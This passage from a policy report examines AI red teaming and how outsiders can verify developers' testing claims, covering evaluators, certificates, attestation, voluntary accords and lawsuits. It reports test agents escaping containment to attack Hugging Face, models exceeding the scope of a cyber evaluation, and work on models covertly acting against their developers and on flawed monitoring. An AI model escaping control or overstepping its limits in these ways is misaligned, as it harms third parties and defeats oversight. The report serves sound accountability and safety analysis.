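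Majumdar and colleagues object that most red teams attack a finished model, when the worst mistakes may have come much earlier, for example in the decision to use AI for the job at all. They want red teams to question a project at seven stages, from conception to retirement, and to examine the people and procedures around the model. They call red teaming "merely a performative exercise" unless companies also track each finding and check that the repair has not created a new problem.

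FAR.AI's leaderboard is open to this objection because the team sent prompts straight to each model and did not test agents or complete products. The attack success rate against a model can overstate or understate the risk of a product that uses it. An email assistant whose model follows 3% of hidden instructions might be safe enough if a person has to approve every outgoing attachment. Another whose model follows only 0.1% could be dangerous if it reads thousands of messages a day and can send files without approval. Bullwinkel and colleagues share the concern, and say Microsoft's red teaming imitates real attacks on end-to-end systems in order to go beyond safety benchmarks for models.

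The best defence of red teaming is that its findings can be useful even when its percentages are not. Feffer and colleagues concede that in every case they studied, red teaming exposed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. Chouldechova and colleagues exempt this kind of work from their criticism, calling it an "existence proof" that can reveal an unforeseen problem without measuring how common it is. A developer that sees the email assistant forward a contract can start fixing the problem without knowing whether the attack works 3% or 30% of the time.

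Some red-team findings have led to fixes. *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*, from FAR.AI, reports that the organisation's red teaming of GPT-5 and its persuasion test prompted fixes by OpenAI and Google. Timm and colleagues attribute the strength of the best safeguards on their leaderboard to more than a year of testing and improvement, and Davies's experience that jailbreaks have become much harder to find is consistent with this. These are testers' own accounts of the value of testing, but the leaderboard gives some independent support. Identical attacks succeeded hundreds of times against two models and never against two others, so effort on safeguards evidently makes models harder to break.

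However, Feffer and colleagues found that most of the vulnerabilities researchers had reported to developers persisted. In one exception, OpenAI changed ChatGPT only after researchers published the vulnerability, 90 days after reporting it to the company.

The criticism that red teaming is security theatre therefore applies mainly to companies that offer "we red-teamed it" as proof of safety, and much less to those that use red teams to find faults and can show what they fixed.

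### What to settle before the test

For two results to be comparable, a standard would have to fix most of the exercise before anyone runs it. In the case of the email assistant, it would need to cover:

- Goals: which actions count as harm, such as sending out a private file, with a check that each of them really is harmful.
- System: the version of the model, its settings and safeguards, and whether testers attack the model alone or the whole product.
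- Attacks: which pool they come from, how testers draw from it, and whether testers may adapt them to the assistant's replies.
- Testers: their skills, hours and level of access.
- Counting: how many attempts each goal gets, and whether the result is a share of attempts or of goals.
- Judging: what counts as a success, who or what decides, and how often the judge is wrong about each product.

MLCommons has started on some of this for single-message jailbreaks, and Feffer and colleagues' list of questions covers much of the rest. Neither specifies how strong a claim the seller wants to make, which determines the number of attempts needed. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of attacks from a pool succeed, a red team needs 299 attempts without a success. For 0.1%, it needs 2,995. If one of the first 299 succeeds, the team can still support the 1% claim, but only if it reaches 473 attempts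 with no further success. A standard would have to specify in advance whether the team may continue after a success. Otherwise a seller could keep testing until it got a favourable result.

Developers can train a model to resist a fixed, known list of attacks, which is why Gray Swan keeps its test items private. A standard could instead specify how attacks are drawn from a pool and let an independent body refresh that pool, so that two products tested in the same month would face the same attacks.

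It could also divide the exercise into a common part, in which every red team would follow the fixed rules and report a success rate, and an open part, in which testers would attack the product however they liked. For the open part, they would report each weakness and its fix, but no success rate. If a seller's assistant passed the common part but revealed the contract in response to an email one tester improvised, the seller would have to disclose both results.

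## Can outsiders verify a company's red teaming?

Even if a company settles every detail of a red-team exercise in advance, buyers may still have to rely on its account of what happened. That account is often a single sentence, such as "we red-teamed this model and fixed what we found". This sentence contains six claims, and outsiders need different evidence to verify each one.

### Six claims in one sentence

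Suppose the seller of the email assistant publishes that sentence. A buyer would probably take it to mean all of the following:

- Test: someone attacked the assistant before it went on sale.
- Scope: the attacks covered the dangers that matter to the buyer, such as hidden instructions in emails.
- Testers: they were independent of the seller and had enough access to find serious faults.
- Version: they attacked the same model and safeguards that customers now use.
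- Findings: the seller has counted everything they found.
- Fixes: someone repeated the attacks, with variations, after the repairs.

The seller could mislead the buyer without writing anything plainly false. Suppose the testers report 20 weaknesses in March. Engineers fix 17, and managers relabel the other three as intended behaviour. In May, the seller switches to a newer model. The seller can still defend every word it wrote, although three weaknesses may remain and nobody has red teamed the version now on sale.

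A developer's claim to have "fixed" the weaknesses its red team found is vague. Many AI weaknesses have no known fix, so often the developer can honestly claim only to have blocked the attacks its testers reported.

### What developers publish about themselves

Most public evidence about a company's red teaming comes from its system cards. A system card that names outside testers is decent evidence that a test took place, because those testers could contradict a false account. It is much weaker evidence of what the test found and what the developer fixed, since only the developer knows what the card leaves out.

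A long-standing problem is that outsiders may not test the version of a model that customers get. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes a warning from the outside evaluators of GPT-4 that nobody could reliably judge the launched model's risky abilities without experimenting on the final version and fine-tuning it themselves. OpenAI has since reported, in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), that it gave outside assessors early checkpoints (copies saved during training) of its o3 model as well as the final launch candidates. That answer is better than most, but a developer can still change a launch candidate, or the classifiers around it, before customers get it.

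Outsiders could check the scope of red teaming more easily if developers published their rules of engagement, the written agreement on targets and limits that ordinary security teams make before an exercise. Readers could then compare what the testers planned to attack with what the developer reported. Sinha and colleagues list such rules among the formal procedures that AI red teaming should borrow.

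Some developers also let an outsider read more than the public can. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) drew on five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public text, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. In a separate review, METR (2026) read an unredacted report and assessed Anthropic's redactions against four criteria. Readers of such a review can learn whether a company withheld important information without seeing the redacted text.

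The reviewer still has to trust the company for some facts. In an earlier review, METR (2025) asked Anthropic to complete a checklist confirming assumptions the assessment depended on, and could not publish the answers at the time. METR acknowledged that its practices would not have held up against a developer trying to game the review. A reviewer reading documents is much more likely to catch weak arguments and honest mistakes than concealment.

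### Government testers

CAISI, the part of NIST that tests frontier models, can run its own attacks. In May 2026, Google, Microsoft, and xAI agreed to give it access to models before release, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated the agreements they had had since 2024. By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments, some on unreleased models. It focuses on cybersecurity and on biological and chemical weapons.

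A July 2025 exercise shows how much a government team can find. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) explains that CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent, which helped it understand the system, and later attacked the version customers were using. CAISI found two new vulnerabilities that it at first thought useless to attackers, and a team with less time or skill might have reported them as harmless. Further work produced an attack that succeeded about half the time and could have given someone remote control of the computers the agent was using.

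OpenAI patched the flaws within one business day, according to TMCnet's *OpenAI Deepens Security Partnerships with US CAISI and UK AISI*. UK AISI tested safeguards against biological misuse. It received internal policy documents and versions of the models with some protections removed, and it sent OpenAI more than a dozen vulnerability reports.

These teams had good access and no product to sell, and CAISI attacked the released version. But OpenAI itself announced the findings and the speed of the repair, and the public learned from Anthropic that CAISI thought highly of Fable 5's repaired safeguards. A buyer can't tell from a total of 40 assessments whether CAISI tested a particular product, which version it had, or what it found.

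Governments can publish more than this. In November 2024, CAISI's predecessor released results from an evaluation of an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet that it had conducted jointly with its UK counterpart. FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation* reports that jailbreaks drew out "answers that should have been prevented". This result is useful to outsiders because it is unflattering to the developer.

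CAISI is commercially independent of the developers but vulnerable to political pressure, and it lacks permanent legal standing. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher who gave up Anthropic equity to become CAISI's director, lost the job after four days. The Washington Post reported that White House officials were concerned about Burns's ties to Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration at the time.

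### Evaluators inside the companies

An embedded evaluator works inside a company and can look at records the company would never send out. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the first such arrangement with METR on 15 October. OpenAI followed on 16 November with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

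At OpenAI, Apollo is investigating whether models could covertly work against their developers. METR is looking for misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce is reviewing the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire is analysing the inner workings of models. None of the four has the general task of checking claims about red teaming against outside attackers, though their work may touch on it. METR has a broader task at Anthropic, which covers the company's risks, incidents and practices.

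The table compares three of the arrangements.

| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months | Approved staff for six weeks |
| Access | Internal systems roughly equal to those of Anthropic's own risk teams | Selected models, training data and monitoring records, and approved employees | A handful of models, selected tests, transcripts and safety documents |
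| Off limits | Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Whatever OpenAI withholds for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons | Anything beyond the agreed list, unless OpenAI approves a request |
| Redaction | Narrow categories defined in advance | Confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
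| Right to publish | Anthropic has no veto, and METR may dispute redactions in public | Two reports, which may explain how redactions limit them | Results on released models only |

Anthropic's terms are stronger on nearly every point. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that employees may talk to METR's team as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risk, except in the restricted categories. However, Anthropic gives this access only to METR. It sorts evaluators into three tiers, and according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, those in the lowest, such as the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, need the company's approval to publish.

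OpenAI's rules on conversations are more restrictive. According to terms quoted by Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal, so readers at least know where the gaps are. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this kind of openness about its own limits "meta-transparency" and treats it as essential to the agreement.

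OpenAI's protocols also provide for disclosure periods. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company wanted time to fix flaws before assessors published them. A delay makes sense until a flaw is fixed, as in coordinated disclosure, but it needs a firm end date, or a finding could stay private until the company has replaced the model. METR has asked developers to accept timely publication and private interviews with staff.

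An embedded evaluator with access like METR's at Anthropic could check nearly all of the seller's claim about its red teaming. The evaluator could look up when a test took place, compare the full list of findings with the published one, find out which version went on sale, and ask the engineers whether anyone retested the fixes.

Assessors with narrower access don't see all of this. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, who objects that no assessor at OpenAI can read the company's Slack messages. That matters for the sample claim, because a weakness an engineer mentions on Slack might never reach a formal report. OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet and that assessors can ask to speak to more employees.

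Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access is not comparable. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots but notes that none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, which is what a buyer would most want to know about the sample claim.

OpenAI and Apollo Research were already in dispute by early December. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) reports that Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, accused OpenAI of reducing the scope of the assessment to part of one model's training. Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access and that Apollo could ask for more. Neither side has publicly identified a request that OpenAI refused, so outsiders can't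 tell who is right. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how that affected its conclusions, which is a good remedy for this problem.

Time limits what outside reviewers can verify, even when they have broad access. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, argues that six people cannot audit a frontier laboratory and will spend most of their capacity keeping up with its paperwork. Some evidence supports his view. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the researchers who investigated OpenAI's agents after the July break-in at Hugging Face had six days on site and delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human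 researcher's.

Retesting after a fix takes more time, and the outside evaluation may have ended by then. After METR and Redwood Research found flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring in the summer of 2026, OpenAI told them it had patched the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

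### Certificates

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers how a company manages its AI work, so the seller of the email assistant could earn one even if the product were easy to attack. An auditor could check that the seller has a policy on testing, a person responsible for it, and records of how it handled each finding.

Such an audit can still bear on the sample claim, because a company that has to keep records finds it harder to lose a finding. But auditors usually check only a sample of the records. If the seller has 200 findings on file and has marked five as fixed without retesting them, an auditor who draws ten files at random has about a 77% chance of missing all five. Sampling also can't catch a finding that nobody wrote down.

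AIUC-1, a certification standard for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, comes closer to what a buyer needs. It combines a review of the company's controls with outside technical testing of the agent, so the certificate rests partly on evidence about the product. A buyer should still ask for the test report, because the certificate alone doesn't show how hard the testers tried or which version they tested. The seller may also have updated the model since then.

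### Proof from the hardware

Technical attestation would let an outsider confirm that a stated test ran on a stated model without seeing the model. It relies on a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor that even the machine's owner can't secretly alter. A test of the email assistant could work like this:

1. The seller loads the model and the test program into the sealed environment.
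2. The processor computes a hash of each, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file.
3. The test runs, and the processor signs a statement containing both hashes and the result.
4. A buyer checks the signature against the chip maker's public key.
5. When the buyer later uses the assistant, the server's processor signs a fresh statement, and the buyer compares the model's hash with the one from the test.

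The fifth step lets outsiders answer the question about versions, whereas with the other methods they mostly have to trust the company. The hash is useful only if it covers the classifiers, settings and standing instructions as well as the model, since a change to any of them could reopen a weakness.

Attestation works best for automated tests. A processor can sign a transcript of what a human red-teamer typed, but it can't confirm that the person was skilled or independent. Attestation also can't show that the seller has published every result, so the seller could run 50 tests and release only the signed statement from the most flattering one. Preventing this would require the seller to register each test publicly before running it.

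The necessary hardware has other uses in AI security. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society ranked this kind of confidential computing fourth in importance among the field's priorities. Their stated purpose was to protect models, code and data while in use, so proof of testing would be a by-product.

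### What each method can check

| Claim | System card | CAISI | Embedded evaluators | Certificate | Technical attestation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test took place | Partly, if it names outside testers | Yes, for its own tests | Yes | Yes, from records | Yes, for automated tests |
| Scope | Only as the developer describes it | Yes, for its own tests | Yes, within their access | Partly, from test plans | Yes, if the test program is public |
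| Testers' independence and access | Only as the developer describes them | Yes, for its own team | Yes, if they can question both sides | Partly, from contracts and roles | No |
| Tested version was released | Only as the developer describes it | Yes, if it tests the released system | Yes, if they can see release records | Seldom under ISO/IEC 42001, more often under AIUC-1 | Yes, if the live server also signs |
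| All findings reported | No | Only its own, if it publishes them | Yes, with broad access | By sample | No |
| Fixes retested | Only as the developer describes it | Yes, if it returns | Yes, if they repeat the attacks | By sample | Yes, for automated tests |

The findings row is the hardest to verify. Only someone with broad access to the company can notice a missing report, and even that person depends on employees writing things down or speaking up. It is easier to check that the model in use is the version that was tested. Attestation and embedded evaluators would work well together here, because the evaluator would establish that the test was good and attestation by the processor would show customers that they are using the model it covered.

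### Are the testers any good?

A buyer who verifies every detail of a red-teaming exercise may still find that the testers were incompetent. In February 2026, OWASP published criteria for choosing an AI red-teaming supplier. Help Net Security's *Picking an AI red teaming vendor is getting harder* summarises the signs of a good supplier: it can reproduce its attacks over several turns of conversation, devises tests that reveal something new, explains what each failure would mean for the business, and has people verify the most serious findings.

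Low-quality red teaming suppliers resell stock collections of jailbreaks as original work, or promise "one-click" testing or complete coverage. Some examine only a model's replies and ignore its actions, such as sending a file. OWASP also warns against scores that nobody can reproduce, and wants logs detailed enough to replay an attack step by step. A later auditor could use those logs to rerun the attack after the repair.

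A competent tester must now also be able to keep the test under control. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute told OpenAI that models from OpenAI and another laboratory had in some cases gone beyond the scope of a routine cyber evaluation. The institute is among the world's most experienced testers, so a buyer should ask a smaller firm how it would contain an agent.

A tester that depends on a developer for its next contract has a reason to soften bad news, and developers usually choose who tests them. Anthropic's own conditions for evaluators include holding no equity in the company and not depending on it financially or operationally. Its partnership with the consultancy Accenture is in some tension with these conditions. Under Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will red-team models and test safeguards, and each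 company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work. That investment may produce excellent testing, but it also gives Accenture a reason to keep Anthropic content. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation.

Other arrangements reduce the problem. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs and must approve the staff. Goodfire's position is more awkward because its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying the company for over $5 billion before Goodfire turned it down. Developers could instead pay into a common fund and let an independent body assign the testers, so that no developer would choose the testers it pays for.

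People who write the rules can also have conflicts of interest. Three contributors to *AI Security Priorities* work for Irregular, which sells red teaming and auditing to frontier laboratories, and the paper recommends developing red teaming specifications and audit protocols. The paper discloses this conflict at length, including that Irregular's researchers helped design the study. RAND gave the disclosure to the peer reviewers and asked them to look for bias. Testing companies could adopt the same practice in their reports on models.

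### What companies have reason to keep secret

Anthropic says it withholds some details of its safety work because they would help malicious actors, and others, such as information about computing power and training, because they are commercially sensitive. Both reasons are fair. A list of working attacks is dangerous until the developer fixes the weaknesses, and possibly afterwards if the attacks work on other models.

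Evaluators can leak secrets as well. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models, and that attackers later probed its publicly accessible systems. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but an organisation that holds secrets from several developers is an obvious target.

The verification methods protect company secrets in different ways. The developer decides what goes into a system card, which protects secrets completely but gives outsiders little information. CAISI can receive sensitive details without publishing them, though companies then have to trust the government. Embedded evaluators can work on the company's own computers, which lowers the risk of a leak, and the company can redact their reports. Certification auditors may read confidential records under contract and publish only the result. Attestation is the best method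 in principle because it proves something about a model without revealing the model.

Redactions are difficult to settle when the information a company wants to keep secret is also evidence of its model's risks. A source told Reuters that this can be true of information companies regard as crucial intellectual property, and that it leads to disputes over redactions. A sensible compromise is to let the evaluator state publicly whether a redaction was justified, as METR can at Anthropic.

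Confidentiality is a weak reason for withholding basic facts about a test. The seller of the email assistant could publish the test dates, the version tested, the number of findings, how many remain open and how many fixes were retested. These facts would not give an attacker a working method, and they would let a buyer recognize the misleading sentence immediately.

### Government-led testing and graded audits

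Under some proposals, developers would no longer choose who tests their models. Lawmakers have drafted bills to give CAISI permanent standing, and in May 2026 the Trump administration was reportedly considering an executive order requiring government review of models before release. A compulsory programme could cover developers that would never volunteer. Gekker and colleagues want governments to share classified threat intelligence with laboratories, and a government red team could use the same intelligence to choose its attacks. But the dismissal of Burns suggests that outsiders could not rely on such a programme's results unless it was protected from political pressure and required to publish at least a summary.

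The experts in Gekker and colleagues' study would start by defining how red teaming should be done. They ranked specifications for top-tier red teaming second for cost-effectiveness. These specifications would define a serious exercise for any tester, public or private. The experts ranked protocols for auditing AI companies and systems seventh for importance.

Another proposal would grade audits on four AI Assurance Levels, from AAL-1, an audit of a system within a limited period, to AAL-4, continuous verification designed to withstand deception by the company. Readers could use the grades to see how much trust an audit requires. At AAL-1, an auditor might accept the company's log of findings as genuine and check whether the fixes match it, while at AAL-4 the auditor would have to be able to detect whether someone had deleted entries before handing over the log.

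## What holds companies to frameworks that are voluntary?

If an auditor finds that someone deleted entries from the log, a seller following a voluntary framework has broken only its own promise, and the framework sets no penalty for that. Any consequences have to come from elsewhere, such as consumer law, the courts, customers, insurers or bad publicity. These consequences matter because companies have a mixed record of keeping voluntary promises.

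### The record since 2023

In 2023, 15 AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and Apple joined them in July 2024. The first was to have both insiders and outsiders red-team new models, with significant attention to weapons, cyberattacks, control of physical systems, self-replication and harms to society such as bias.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and checked them against what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company and agreed on about 76% of the 480 decisions, and the whole team settled the disagreements. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%.

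The average score for red teaming was only 35%, and six of the 16 companies scored zero. Seven companies had published adequate evidence of in-house red teaming, and eight had done so for external red teaming. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had covered all the risks named in the commitment.

A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence. Only one of the eight commitments required public reporting, so a company could have tested thoroughly and still scored badly. A point for red teaming also doesn't show that the testing was good, because the commitment didn't specify how much was enough. The scores contain at least one inconsistency. The average for protecting model weights is 17% in one part of the paper and 23% in another, entirely because Palantir gets zero in the text and full marks in the table.

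Companies seem to have been most reliable where a promise already suited them, so the commitments may not have changed their behavior much. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and those that signed that September averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the promises better. Every company reported what its models could do, which also helps to sell them, but only two had agreements to share non-public information about risks with the government.

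The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is a more recent and harsher assessment. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June. Anthropic came first with a C+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. No company got more than a C+ for risk assessment, the category that includes outside testing before release. The institute concluded that company safety frameworks "have weak teeth" because they sometimes lack numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits or a clear statement of who decides.

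The institute campaigns on AI risk. One of its indicators, whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence, measures opinions more than practices. Its grades also depend on the reviewers' judgement. But its complaint about thresholds and decision-makers is easy to check against the frameworks, and is true of several.

### A federal framework that the public cannot read

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 created another voluntary arrangement, this time for the government to examine models before release. The order appears in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Its main provisions are these:

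- Agencies develop classified benchmarks for the cyber capabilities of AI models, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models".
- Developers may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to "other trusted partners", whom the government helps to choose.
- Nothing in this part of the order authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for new models.

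The order concerns what a model can do, and doesn't mention red teaming. Officials could use the 30 days to attack a model's safeguards, but the order doesn't require them to.

The administration had considered a stricter approach. Some officials compared the planned oversight to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves medicines, according to Tech Policy Press. EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* reports that a draft allowed up to 90 days for review, which industry representatives said would slow releases. Trump postponed signing the earlier version because he thought it would get in the way of America's lead over China, CBS News reported. Critics of the final order, including the head of the Alliance for Secure AI, told Roll Call (2026) that Congress should make the reviews mandatory.

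The administration finished the framework by its 1 August deadline and briefed selected companies on 4 August, but didn't publish the text. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers closed models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities and national security risks, but defines neither term clearly. It excludes open models. During a review, the model stays in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it. Officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit versions close to the ones they would release, which would reduce the problem of the tested model differing from the released one.

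CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September. No report of its publication has appeared since.

Outsiders cannot judge whether a company complies with a text they have never seen. They don't know which models it covers, so if a company says nothing about a review, they can't tell whether it declined one or never qualified. Neither the company nor the government has to publish the results or confirm that a review took place. Sam Altman has said that OpenAI submitted its Astra model and found the process "productive", but the public can't find out what the reviewers asked for or whether OpenAI did it. Only the government and the participating companies can judge compliance, and both benefit if the process appears to be working.

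Secrecy also affects companies that the White House didn't brief. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* pointed out that these companies might have to decide whether to join without knowing the terms. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that a coalition from the left and right wanted the White House to publish the text, and that open-source developers had largely missed out on the preview.

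There are good reasons to keep the benchmarks secret. If they were public, a developer could train a model to score just below the threshold, and foreign governments could learn which abilities worry American officials. The order also promises to protect companies' confidential information. But these reasons don't justify withholding the whole framework, which isn't classified. *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that a White House official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone", which does little to explain the decision. The White House could publish the procedure, the definitions and a list of reviewed models while keeping the test questions secret.

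Companies may feel pressure to take part even when a framework is voluntary. The law firm Taft, in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, expects that taking part may become an industry norm. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the government used export controls to force Claude Fable 5 off the market, so a developer that declines a review has to consider what else officials could do.

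### The September accord

On 29 September, Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed a one-page accord on "Super Intelligence", the administration's new name for AI. Each company promised four layers of oversight: controls on its models, an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes the signatories as saying it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time.

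Trump called the accord "morally binding". The law firm Baker Botts notes in *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism. Kumari adds in *US AI accord* that it has no common auditor or single testing method.

At a meeting on 3 December, the administration and the companies agreed that each company would hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. These dates make the accord easier to check than the 2023 commitments, because anyone can ask in January who the auditors are. However, the board committees will only "aim to" review compliance by the end of that month.

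### What outsiders can use instead

The following forms of pressure do not depend on a law about red teaming. The table summarizes the general position in the United States, though details vary by state.

| Pressure | What triggers it | Who can use it | What they must prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law against deceptive claims | A misleading statement about testing or safeguards | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), state attorneys general and, under some state laws, customers | The statement was likely to mislead reasonable people about something that mattered to their decision |
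| Negligence | Harm | The injured person or organisation | The company owed them reasonable care, failed to take it, and so caused the harm |
| Public nuisance | Conduct that endangers the public | Mainly state and local governments | The conduct interferes seriously and unreasonably with public safety |
| Purchasing terms | A missing assurance before the sale, or a broken term after it | The buyer | Nothing before the sale, and afterwards a breach and any loss it caused |
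| Insurance | An application, a renewal or a claim | The insurer | Nothing to refuse cover, but a false and important answer to cancel it |
| Reputation | News of a failure | Anyone | Nothing in court, though the news has to be believable |

### Deceptive claims

The seller of the email assistant doesn't have to promise anything about red teaming, but if it advertises that "we red-teamed this model and fixed what we found", consumer law applies to that statement. The FTC would have to show that customers would reasonably understand the statement to mean something untrue, and that this could affect whether they bought the product. It could act before a thief stole a contract, and it would not have to show that the seller meant to deceive anyone.

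The FTC's power to demand documents and testimony is as important as its power to punish. An investigator with the full list of findings can see that managers relabelled three of them as intended behaviour, which an outsider cannot tell from the sentence alone.

In 2026, the FTC opened an investigation into possible unfair or deceptive practices at several leading AI companies. It confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. According to Baker Botts, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson has warned against letting companies use safety concerns to lobby for rules that would shut out competitors, but he and Trump have promised to enforce existing laws strictly. The investigation has not yet established that either company deceived anyone.

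If the FTC finds that a company's voluntary promise was deceptive, the promise could become binding. FTC privacy settlements have commonly lasted 20 years and required regular outside assessments, with fines if the company breaks the terms. A similar settlement over AI testing could require the company to keep a record of every red-team finding and let an assessor check the repairs.

The FTC could investigate a specific claim, such as "independent experts tested this version for 300 hours", by asking for contracts and timesheets, but it could do little with a vague one like "we take security seriously".

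### California's case against OpenAI

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. During a test, hundreds of agents running on experimental OpenAI models reached the internet and attacked the company for about two and a half days. The state alleges public nuisance and violations of its Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices.

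The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI puts safeguards on the models it releases but deliberately omits or removes them during experiments and training. It also alleges that OpenAI's test environment was flawed and that the company failed to supervise the agents properly. According to the complaint, OpenAI assured the public that it ran these tests under strict control and constant oversight, yet it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped in the weeks before the attack. The complaint adds that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

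The first allegation is the weakest by itself. Frontier safety frameworks already provide for capability tests on models with fewer refusals. If a court treated removing safeguards as wrongful in itself, companies would have a reason to run less informative tests. The state's stronger argument is that a company that removes safeguards must contain the model more carefully. The allegation about public assurances is easier to test, because a court can compare OpenAI's statements with its records.

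The two sides disagree most about whether OpenAI should have seen the attack coming. Attorney General Rob Bonta calls it "entirely foreseeable", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), while OpenAI has called it a "warning shot" for the world. Bonta adds that OpenAI had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. In CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, a company spokesperson replies that the suit singles out OpenAI for a challenge that "every major AI lab" has identified. That may be a fair complaint about the state's choice of target, but it does little to show that the attack was unforeseeable, since a careful lab would prepare for a danger that every lab has identified.

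International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that OpenAI told the state it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. That figure counts reported losses of control, not confirmed cyberattacks. California complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. OpenAI says it has published a detailed technical report, commissioned an independent one and strengthened its safeguards. No court has ruled on the allegations.

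The state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the two named OpenAI entities would owe $400,000 between them, which is trivial for a company of OpenAI's size. The total could be much larger if the court counted violations differently. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and it wants a court order that changes how the company works. The order would probably matter most, because it could set conditions for future tests.

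Public nuisance claims have an advantage over deception claims for enforcing safe testing, because they don't depend on what a company promised or whether it sold the model. They are also less predictable, because a judge would have to decide whether the danger to the public outweighs the social value of the testing, without an agreed standard for containing a red-team exercise.

Other states are making a wider range of claims. Florida sued OpenAI and Altman on 1 June over ChatGPT, alleging negligence, strict liability and fraudulent misrepresentation as well as deceptive practices and public nuisance. PPC Land (2026) reports that Florida wants up to $10,000 per violation. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that at least eight states were suing OpenAI over harm from its chatbot by the time California sued.

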